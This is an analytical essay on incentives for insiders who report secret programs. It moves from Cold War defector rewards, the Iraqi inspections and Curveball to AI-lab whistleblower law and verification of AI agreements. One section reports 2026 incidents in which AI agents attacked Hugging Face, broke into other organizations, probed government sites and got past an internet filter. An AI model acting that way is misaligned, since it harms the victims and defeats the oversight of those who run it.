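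No said he would not have followed the leaflet's instructions because American fighters would probably have shot him down. He also thought North Korean pilots would not have believed the offer and did not know what a dollar could buy. In his view, a guarantee of freedom and a job in America would have been more persuasive.

He put the chance that an escape would fail at 80 percent. Relocation protects only people who get away, and the inequality from the economic models leaves out the risk that they don't. In the earlier example, relocation cut the official's cost of reporting to $800,000, below the $1 million that reporting was worth to him. If the official also sees a 5 percent chance of being caught on the way out, with the same $10 million loss, his cost rises to $1.3 million and he stays silent.

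The Americans were also slow to pay. The Air Force had set no money aside, and President Dwight Eisenhower disliked paying defectors and looked for ways to avoid it. More than eight months after the landing, a bank offered No a trust fund that would pay him $5,000 at once and $250 a month, with no access to the rest. He refused to sign for two days because he suspected a trick. The CIA wanted the government to pay in full so that it could tell other contacts that America kept its word.

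Clark also hoped that the offer would make communist commanders distrust their own pilots. According to a British military paper cited by Friedman, American pilots shot down 13.6 percent of the MiGs they met in the 90 days after the offer, compared with 4.4 percent in the 90 days before. Some officers thought the enemy had grounded its best pilots because they might defect. But American fighters had also begun to attack MiGs as they took off and landed, and the Soviet Union was withdrawing its experienced pilots at about the same time. If an offer does make a government suspicious, the government may restrict the travel of the people a verification body wants to hear from.

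### Gold across the Taiwan Strait

Taiwan and China paid each other's pilots to defect for decades, so their rewards allow a rough check on whether more money brought more defectors. The table shows what Taiwan paid and how many pilots had come from China since 1960. The figures come from Taipei Times (2022), Taiwan Today, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) and two Los Angeles Times reports on the same pilot, *Chinese Pilot Defects to Taiwan With MIG; 13th to Flee Since ’60* and *The World*.

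| Year | Reward | Arrivals since 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1,000 taels of gold, about $42,500 | 1 flight |
| 1977 | – | 5 flights |
| 1983 | $1.5 million in gold | – |
| 1987 | about $2 million in gold | 13 pilots |

The reward's dollar value grew about 35-fold between 1960 and 1983, mostly because the price of gold rose from $35 an ounce to nearly $400. The weight of gold offered roughly tripled, from about 37 kilograms to about 120. Arrivals became more frequent, from one every three or four years before 1977 to almost one a year afterwards. But China was also opening up in those years, and its pilots could learn more about life elsewhere, so the larger reward may explain little of the increase in arrivals.

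Very few pilots came, considering the size of the reward. One defecting pilot told Taiwan Today that a Chinese worker earned the equivalent of $15 to $20 a month. At $20, a reward of $1.5 million was worth more than 6,000 years of wages. China had several thousand combat aircraft, but only about eight pilots took the reward over ten years. Pilots could also escape in their aircraft, which a weapons scientist or a ministry official cannot do.

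Defectors usually denied that money was their reason. "I came for freedom, not for money," said Liu Chih-yuan, a pilot who was due about $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times. Pilots had good reason to say this in public, and their hosts had good reason to publicize it. The case of Li Xianbin, who flew a bomber to Taiwan in 1965, is more informative. Taipei Times' *Taiwan in Time* (2015) reports that he had clashed with his superiors over promotion and had lost several relatives in a famine. He turned south without warning while his two crewmates tried to stop him, so counting the whole crew as defectors would triple the apparent response.

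China's figures have the same problem. In September 1988 the Chinese military claimed that 101 Taiwanese air force officers had come over in 43 aircraft since the late 1940s (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988). That is more than two per aircraft, and some of them may have had no choice. China abolished its rewards at the same time to improve relations, but a Taiwanese major, Lin Hsien-shun, still flew to China the following year. One case proves little, and he may have expected to be looked after, but he did not need a published reward to go.

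A Taiwanese defense official told the Taipei Times (2002) that Lin had serious family problems and that another pilot, who flew to China in 1981, had been heavily in debt. The official was unsure how much these problems explained the defections, but said that knowing about them had helped Taiwan prevent more. A government that learns why insiders defect can look for the same problems in others.

China has since resumed recruiting Taiwanese pilots, this time through agents. The War Zone's *Taiwanese Pilot Planned CH-47 Defection To China* (2023) quotes an indictment in which Chinese agents asked a lieutenant colonel to fly a helicopter to a Chinese aircraft carrier. Press reports put the promised payment at up to $15 million. The authorities arrested him before he flew.

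### Paying colleagues to report the would-be defector

Governments can also reward the people around an insider for reporting them. In 2017 Beijing's state security bureau began offering between 10,000 and 500,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $73,000, for information about spies. National rules followed in 2022, with rewards of 100,000 yuan or more for the most valuable tips. The rules also promise protection to people whose reports put them or their close relatives in danger, so China offers its informers both money and protection, as a foreign body would offer its own.

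These rewards are much smaller than the millions that Taiwan paid, but a colleague who calls a hotline gives up almost nothing. Suppose ten people could notice an official copying documents or moving money. If each has a 2 percent chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to about 40 percent. China publicizes cases in which citizens caught spies, but it has published nothing showing how many real insiders the rewards exposed or deterred.

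Some governments even punish people for learning of the offer. No told Friedman that in North Korea, picking up and reading an enemy leaflet was a capital crime. Friends therefore had good reason not to discuss an offer or help each other judge whether it was genuine.

### Standing offers from Washington and Seoul

The largest permanent program of this kind is Rewards for Justice, which the US State Department has run since 1984. It pays for information about terrorism and, more recently, about foreign cyberattacks and North Korea's sanctions evasion. It can also relocate informants and their immediate families. By the department's count, it has paid more than $250 million to more than 125 people, an average of about $2 million each.

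In 2003 an Iraqi businessman received $30 million, about an eighth of the total, for revealing that Saddam Hussein's sons were hiding in his house in Mosul. He had sheltered the two men for weeks before he reported them, which makes him a fairly clear example of someone who responded to a large offer. The United States took him out of Iraq, but according to press reports, gunmen killed his brother the following year.

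The reward for Osama bin Laden reached $25 million after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and nobody collected it. American intelligence found him in 2011 by tracing his courier. Only relatives and close followers knew where he lived, and they could hardly have spent the money safely if anyone had learned where it came from.

No public evaluation of Rewards for Justice measures how many informants would have come forward without payment. The State Department normally keeps recipients' names secret, so outsiders cannot ask them. Most publicly known recipients helped to find fugitives. A tip about a fugitive's location is easier to verify than one about a secret weapons program, because police can check whether the person is there.

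South Korea's offer is closer to what a verification body would want. In March 2017 its government raised the maximum payment for North Koreans who bring information useful to national security from 250 million to 1 billion won (about $860,000). It also raised the maximum for those who arrive with a warship or military aircraft from 150 million to 1 billion won. Officials said some elite North Koreans hesitated to leave because they worried about making a living in the South. This fits No's later view that a guarantee of freedom and a job would have persuaded pilots more than cash.

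Total arrivals in South Korea did not rise after the payment increased, with 1,418 defectors in 2016, 1,127 in 2017 and 1,137 in 2018. These totals are a poor test of the higher payment, which was meant for a small number of officials, officers and scientists whose arrivals the government often conceals. Most defectors are women from provinces near the Chinese border who know no state secrets. North Korea's border closure during the pandemic then cut the total to 63 in 2021, which obscured any effect of the payments. South Korea reported about ten elite defectors in 2023, more than in any year since 2017. Many had been diplomats or students abroad, who could defect without first escaping North Korea. The North had begun recalling such people after the pandemic, and this may have influenced them more than the money did.

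### The power to take Iraqi scientists abroad

The nearest precedent for a relocation offer by a verification body comes from Iraq. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to take the person's family abroad as well. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which looked for nuclear weapons, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, which looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

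Neither body ever took a scientist out of Iraq for an interview, but both tried to hold private interviews inside the country. The table shows how these went, based on UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, Blix's speech to the Security Council in Al-Bab's *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* and IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

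| Inspectors | People asked or interviewed | Spoke in private on the inspectors' terms |
|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC, early 2003 | 13 | 0 |
| UNMOVIC, by March 7 | 38 | 10 |
| UNMOVIC, by its departure on March 18 | 54 | 14 |
| IAEA, whole period | 17 | 2 |

The IAEA's interviewees at first insisted on having an Iraqi official in the room. Later they agreed to talk alone but wanted a recording, presumably to be able to prove what they had said. Only two of the 17 were interviewed without a recording. Seven of UNMOVIC's first ten private interviews took place in a single week, after Iraq apparently began encouraging people to attend without officials. The scientists seem to have responded mainly to what their own government wanted.

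Nobody went abroad, partly for lack of time. The resolution did not settle where to hold interviews or who would grant asylum. In January 2003, Time magazine's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that UNMOVIC would start inviting scientists to Cyprus within days. Cyprus had agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant asylum, although Britain and the United States had offered to take people. On March 7, Blix was still telling the Security Council that he would request such interviews "shortly", and the inspectors left 11 days later. The IAEA agreed on a location, asylum guarantees and whom to interview only just before the inspections stopped.

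The inspectors also disagreed with Washington about their job. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors Try to Fill Gaps in Iraqi Declaration* reports that Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted interviews abroad to have high priority, and Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists* describes an American request that UNMOVIC aggressively court defections. Blix replied that his team would not "abduct anybody" and was not "a defection agency". He valued defectors as sources, but the British Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003* records his doubt about whether inspectors could take people abroad if the Iraqi government would not let them go. Inspectors also need the host government's cooperation every day, and openly recruiting defectors could have lost them access to sites.

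At least one scientist, Faleh Hassan, a physicist who had once worked on Iraq's nuclear program, publicly claimed that inspectors had tried to use his wife's illness to lure him abroad. He called this "Mafia-like" and said he would never leave, according to The Independent's *UN team 'acted like Mafia', says Iraqi scientist*. He was speaking in Baghdad, where even a scientist tempted by the offer would have had to say the same thing.

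The refusals are also hard to interpret because most of the scientists had no great secret to reveal. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear program. If 75 percent of scientists would refuse a private interview whether or not there was a hidden program, a refusal is not evidence of one. American officials had treated the refusals as evidence that Iraq was hiding something.

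### Relatives who stay behind

The inspectors knew that families were the main difficulty. IAEA (2002) lists the consent of relatives and the protection of people taken abroad among the questions the agency had to settle. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said he would hold interviews abroad if the scientists could be sure of either political asylum or a safe return to Iraq. Nobody outside Saddam Hussein's government could guarantee a safe return.

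StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2002) criticized the resolution for taking too narrow a view of family. A scientist could bring a spouse and children, but Iraq also punished parents, uncles, aunts and cousins. According to DVIDS's *Powell at U.N*, Powell told the Security Council that Saddam Hussein had ordered officials to treat anyone who agreed to leave as a spy. An Iraqi defector told American television that the authorities threatened scientists' remaining relatives. Both claims are plausible, but much of Powell's other evidence proved wrong, and nobody has independently confirmed either claim.

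Iraq had already shown what it would do to insiders who fled. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the country's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in 1995 with his brother and their wives and children. He returned the next year after the government promised him a pardon, and within days gunmen killed him, his brother and other members of the family.

The danger to relatives can outweigh even a generous offer. With relocation, the official in the earlier example has a margin of $200,000 in favor of reporting. Suppose that six of his relatives stay behind, and that serious harm to any one of them would be as bad for him as losing $2 million. A 2 percent chance of such harm to each adds $240,000 to his expected loss from reporting, which is enough to keep him silent.

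Taking more relatives along also makes a leak more likely, because each of them has to know of the plan. If every person who knows has a 5 percent chance of giving it away by accident, the plan leaks about 14 percent of the time with three companions and about 54 percent of the time with 15. Insiders who are single, or whose families already live abroad, are therefore much easier to bring out. No Kum-sok's mother had reached South Korea before he did, but North Korea reportedly executed five of his fellow pilots after he left, and no relocation program would have covered them.

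### Defectors who invented their evidence

The most damaging false report came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He arrived in Germany in 1999, asked for asylum, and told German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. American analysts relied on German summaries and had almost no direct access to him. In February 2003 Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the Security Council as established fact. Democracy Now!'s *Powell Addresses the UN Security Council* pointed out the next day that his speech also drew on unnamed defectors.

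UNMOVIC had already checked the claim, and Blix told the Council on March 7 that several inspections had found food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed equipment, but no sign of mobile weapons production. Inspectors who visited the site al-Janabi had described found a wall where he had said the trucks drove in. In 2011 he admitted to a British newspaper that he had made the story up.

The case does not establish that the promise of asylum led al-Janabi to lie. He said that Germany had granted him asylum before he told his story and that he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since people who lie to gain asylum can lose it. Either way, he had more to gain than residence, and governments that already believed in the weapons were ready to believe him. Another source, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, also told the Americans about mobile laboratories.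 The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in 2002 that this second source was a fabricator, but Powell's speech still included his claims.

After fleeing Iraq in 1995, Hussein Kamel told UN inspectors that the country had destroyed its banned weapons, which turned out to be largely true. His flight also frightened the government into handing over a huge collection of documents about its past programs, which provided more evidence than his interviews did. American officials quoted him on what Iraq had once made but rarely mentioned that he had said it was destroyed.

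Offering refuge in exchange for information attracts impostors as well as honest insiders, and the impostors face less danger at home. The SEC pays an award only after a case succeeds, so a false tip earns nothing. But a defector needs refuge immediately, before anyone can check the story, and a government that later discovers a lie can stop an allowance but can hardly send the person back to be killed. If residence abroad is worth $300,000 to someone with no secrets, and an invented story has a one in three chance of securing it, lying is worth about $100,000 on average.

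Physical evidence reduces this problem, because an inspector can visit a building or test a document. The IAEA examined papers from several governments that described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, and concluded that they were forged. But a rule that admitted only people with documents would turn away some honest insiders, as the cost of a qui tam suit does. It could also push people to take documents out of a guarded site, which is often the most dangerous part of an escape.

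### Mordechai Vanunu

Some state insiders disclose weapons programs without any offer. Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site until 1985 and secretly took about 60 photographs there. After losing his job, he left the country and gave his story to London's *Sunday Times*. Nuclear scientists who examined his evidence estimated that Israel had produced enough material for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most experts had believed.

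He had no protection during the weeks the newspaper spent checking his account. A woman working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, befriended him in London and persuaded him to travel to Rome with her. Agents drugged him there and took him to Israel by ship. He had already disappeared when the *Sunday Times* published the story on October 5, 1986.

Vanunu would have come forward without the offers made in the other cases, but protection would have mattered after he spoke. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has refused to let him leave the country. Norway rejected his asylum request that year, and documents later revealed that it did so partly to avoid being seen as acting against Israel.

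## What is known about insiders at AI companies

An employee who reports an AI company in San Francisco or London is likely to risk money, future work and, for some foreign staff, the right to stay in the country, but not the 18 years in prison that Vanunu risked. Lab insiders have publicly criticized their employers many times since 2024, but there is little evidence on how many would report a violation to an authority.

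### What a lab insider stands to lose

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Anyone who loses the job forfeits the unvested shares. Suppose an engineer receives $1 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and the company triples in value in the first year. At the end of that year she has $2.25 million in unvested shares, so a 50 percent chance of dismissal means an expected loss of more than $1.1 million, before any lost salary. The engineer in the earlier examples had an expected loss of $400,000.

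In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity, which employees normally keep when they leave. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the terms would have barred signers indefinitely from criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left without signing and put nearly $2 million at risk. This was 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit. The $2 million was about 300 times the yearly income loss that Dey and colleagues measured among people who reported fraud.

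OpenAI apologized after the press coverage and promised not to enforce the terms. AIWI cites an online post according to which more than 500 former employees had already signed, and only five have publicly confirmed that OpenAI released them. Many of those who signed probably had nothing critical to say and gave up little by signing, so these numbers don't show that 500 people withheld criticism for money.

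Confidentiality is a separate problem because good evidence of a violation often contains trade secrets, and labs do sue over these. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets to OpenAI, though that case had nothing to do with reporting a violation. United States federal law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not mention foreign governments or international bodies, so an engineer who sent trade secrets to a verification body abroad could not count on it.

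Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a researcher whom three of them refuse to hire has lost much of the market for that skill. AIWI documented six named insiders from AI and technology companies. Three of them founded organizations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they criticized. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. These people are well known, and someone without a public reputation would find it harder to start an organization.

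Foreign staff in the United States often hold an H-1B visa, which depends on the employer that sponsored it. When the job ends, they normally have 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests giving international AI whistleblowers S visas, which are reserved for people who help with criminal or terrorism cases. The government can grant at most 250 of these a year, and someone who reports a breach of a civil rule might not qualify.

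### How a company can find the source

Insiders with a lot to lose have less to fear if the company cannot identify them. In February 2026, insiders told journalists that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. According to AIWI, the team used it to compare news articles with internal communications and work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

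This kind of search works quickly because each extra detail removes suspects. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and a leak draws on three documents, each read by a tenth of the staff. If reading one document doesn't make someone more or less likely to have read the others, about 300 people have read the first, 30 have read the first two, and three have read all of them. An insider who tells investigators more is therefore easier for the company to identify. A verification body could protect its sources by withholding some details, but it would then have less evidence to show the other parties to an agreement.

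Even when a company knows which employee raised a concern, that employee may be unable to prove retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either.

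### What the law protects at the end of 2026

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections usually cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report a violation of law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that these laws did not protect them adequately because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

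California's Labor Code section 1102.5 protects public and private employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or inside the company (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, 2025). The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The final text covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

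Suppose an engineer who maintains data centers notices a huge training run that the company has hidden from regulators. Because she does not work on safety, SB 53 does not protect her if she reports the run only because she thinks it is dangerous. If hiding the run breaks a law, the older statute should protect her. An international agreement would help people like her only after governments wrote its rules into national law.

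The table compares these laws with the main federal proposal and the EU rules. None of them offers a reward.

| | California, general law | California, SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | Not passed | Covers the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees in California | Staff who manage critical safety risks | Current and former employees, contractors | People whose contracts fall under EU law |
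| What they can report | Violation of any law | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Violations of federal AI law, security lapses, substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |

U.S. senators from both parties introduced the federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, consider it the strongest proposal because an employee would not have to show that anyone broke the law to be protected. They give the example of someone who foresees that a model could escape from a test and attack another company. It is unclear whether any current law would protect that person for warning the government in advance.

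Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defense bill at the end of that month. If neither the act nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

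Other federal bills could reduce what states offer. The FRONTIER Act would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would protect whistleblowers and override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

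New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has publicly asked workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to send confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The state's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose safety measures and report incidents, takes effect in January 2027 and will give her more to enforce. Connecticut has passed a law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, which Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* contrasts with the broader duties in other states.

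The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can report anonymously in any EU language, and they receive updates and answer questions through a secure inbox (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission warned that for the first eight months, nobody would have legal protection against retaliation for breaking a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered such reports since August 2, 2026.

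An engineer in California can use the AI Office's reporting tool, but without EU protection. AIWI compares this access from abroad with the SEC's program, which paid 20 percent of its 2021 awards to people outside the United States. The comparison makes the AI Office's tool look more attractive than it is, because the SEC pays large awards and the AI Office pays nothing.

### How many reports have arrived

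The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes the tool but gives no count of reports. AI CERTs, a vendor whose figures need some caution, says no data on AI Act tips existed in early 2026. It also says the Commission received 20 whistleblower reports in 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, and has received about 100 messages a year through its antitrust channels since 2017.

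If the AI Office received reports at the first of these rates, it would get fewer than two a month. The tool could still be useful, since only a few companies develop the most capable models and one good report could matter a great deal. The number would not show whether violations were rare or staff were afraid to report them.

California should provide the first regular American figures on reports by insiders at AI companies. SB 53 requires the state's attorney general to publish anonymized yearly totals of reports from protected employees, starting in 2027. The totals will leave out reports made through internal channels or to the press.

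### What AI staff say about reporting

The best-designed survey of lab insiders comes from AIWI and Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers the concerns they have seen, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. It was still recruiting in June 2026.

Anonymity makes it hard to verify that survey respondents work at a lab. AIWI recruits through controlled entry points, asks simple questions that only an insider could answer, and removes contradictory responses. It also monitors how people move through the questionnaire, which may worry those who most fear exposure. The people who respond are likely to trust AIWI already or to have a grievance.

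Such selection can severely distort any survey result. Suppose 300 of 15,000 employees respond and 60 percent of them, or 180 people, say they would report a serious violation to an authority. Nobody knows what the other 14,700 would say, so the share of all employees who would say this could in principle be anywhere between 1 and 99 percent. It is surely not near either end, but a precise figure would depend on assumptions about those who did not respond.

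Interviews tell us more about why insiders stay silent than about how many do. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to publish whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former lab employees and reports that many do not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A ban on dismissal would do little for that person, because it is hard to prove in court that being assigned to duller projects was retaliation.

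The companies' answers suggest why staff are poorly informed. In Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said it had a public whistleblowing policy, xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Employees can read a private policy, but outside lawyers and journalists cannot assess it. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

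Surveys of ordinary businesses are larger but less relevant. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees, most of whom use AI tools that other companies built. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior internally, while 90 percent of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns. This gap still suggests that asking lab managers is a poor way to learn whether their staff feel free to speak.

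To advise an AI whistleblower office, Beri and Baker studied whistleblowers from many industries. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020 and recorded dozens of details about each.

| Among 30 notable whistleblowers | Share |
|---|---|
| Had an apparent moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
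| Suffered career damage | 43–57% |
| Received death threats | 13% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |
| First reported inside the organization | 50% |

Beri and Baker recommend rewards of 10 to 30 percent of the sanction, partly because money played a role in 27 percent of cases even though it was rarely available. The inference is reasonable, but their sample contains only people who spoke up and succeeded, so it leaves out anyone who stayed silent because nobody offered money. The evidence for strong moral motives has the same weakness, since people with strong convictions are the most likely to report without payment.

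They warn that the share of anonymous reports is probably low because the cases are famous ones, and journalists prefer stories with a named source. AIWI's recent cases support this. Besides the six named insiders, AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously, all through journalists. It concludes that anonymous disclosure is now far more common than public disclosure. The trend is uncertain, because the named cases stretch over many years and AIWI selected both groups from a pool of more than 70. OpenAI and xAI account for 11 of the 16 anonymous cases, which may partly reflect how closely reporters watch those two companies.

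### Speaking out and handing over evidence

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The letter shows that many lab insiders worry about what their employers are building and will say so publicly, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would report a violation.

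Signing a letter doesn't require disclosing confidential information, so it breaks no nondisclosure agreement. It is also fairly safe when many others sign. If the companies had punished ten of the 1,300 signers, and each had lost $2 million, the average signer would have faced an expected loss of about $15,000. In the leak example, by contrast, the company had only three suspects, one of whom was the source. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training partly in response to the letter, which suggests that signers were not strongly defying their managers.

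People who resign with a public warning give up more. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reports that an Anthropic researcher left in February 2026, saying he wanted to write poetry about the times, and that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. In September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he gave up unvested equity. His choice is good evidence that money does not keep every lab insider quiet.

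But an employee who resigns can no longer observe what the company does. A worried researcher who stays could therefore be more useful to a verification body than one who leaves and gives interviews.

The insiders who talk anonymously to journalists come closer to reporting, since they reveal specific facts that their employers want to keep private. They may choose the press because much of what worries them is legal, so a regulator could do nothing about it, or because they trust reporters to keep a secret. At least two of AIWI's six named insiders did go to regulators. Krupski reported Tesla to safety authorities, and Shane Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission about a Microsoft image generator.

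### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Researchers have documented AI models that tried to deceive users, evade restrictions or get into other computer systems (Merken and Scarcella 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Several such incidents became public between July and September 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

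Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent got past a filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot.

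| Incident | Company | Who first made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | The victim, then OpenAI |
| Break-ins at three organizations, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fourth hacking incident | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Probing of US government sites, summer | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Agent that got past an internet filter, September | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Companies disclosed four of the five incidents and a victim disclosed the other. No insider is known to have disclosed any of them first. Employees may still have found the problems and privately pressed their managers to publish. The list leaves out any incident that a company kept secret, which is the kind an insider program is meant to uncover. All five happened at OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are a poor guide to how incidents at Google or Meta would surface.

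Legal duties may explain some of the openness. SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January. Companies also have a reason to disclose an incident before the victim does if they expect the victim to notice it.

Insiders can report only what they know, and AI agents can cause harm that their operators have not noticed. No offer to insiders can prompt a report in such cases. The Hugging Face attack may have been one of them. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only after the victim had announced the break-in, so before then there may have been nobody inside the company who could have reported it.

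Insiders at AI companies have mostly revealed decisions their companies made. The anonymous cases that AIWI collected include OpenAI cutting the time for safety tests from months to days, and a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. After the press published the Meta rules, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Many people inside a company know about such a decision, and it can stay in effect for months without any victim who could trace the harm back to it.

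A forbidden training run would be more like these decisions than like the attack on Hugging Face. Managers would have to order it, engineers would have to carry it out, and no outside company would find an intruder in its systems. Insiders would therefore be among the few people able to reveal it, and they would have to do so while their employer searched for the source.

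## What the evidence predicts for a relocation offer to AI insiders

Several plans for checking compliance with an international AI agreement rely on insiders to report forbidden training runs, and some would offer those insiders asylum. Most of the evidence these plans cite comes from the SEC whistleblower program, which does not relocate anyone.

### What the proposals offer insiders

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. It includes whistleblowers among the methods a country can use without the suspected country's consent. Governments would offer whistleblowers money, job protection, legal support and anonymous channels, and would cooperate to protect them across borders. Relocation is not among the measures listed.

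Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the three received $83 million. The case shows that insiders can expose violations at a bank that an American regulator can fine, but it is weak evidence about a secret government program. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state could stop employees from contacting inspectors, or keep its team small.

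Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list whistleblower programs as one of six layers of verification. They consider such programs simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Large projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Data center builders and suppliers would add to these totals.

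Baker and colleagues suggest getting around surveillance by having employers regularly send staff to a building that the verification body controls. Every visit would be the same length, so someone who reported a violation would not stand out. They mention asylum, rewards and a stronger safety culture as possible extra incentives. As evidence that whistleblowing works, they cite the roughly $2 billion in fines that SEC tips helped to produce in 2023. They doubt that incentives would overcome a serious effort to divide up the work and choose loyal staff.

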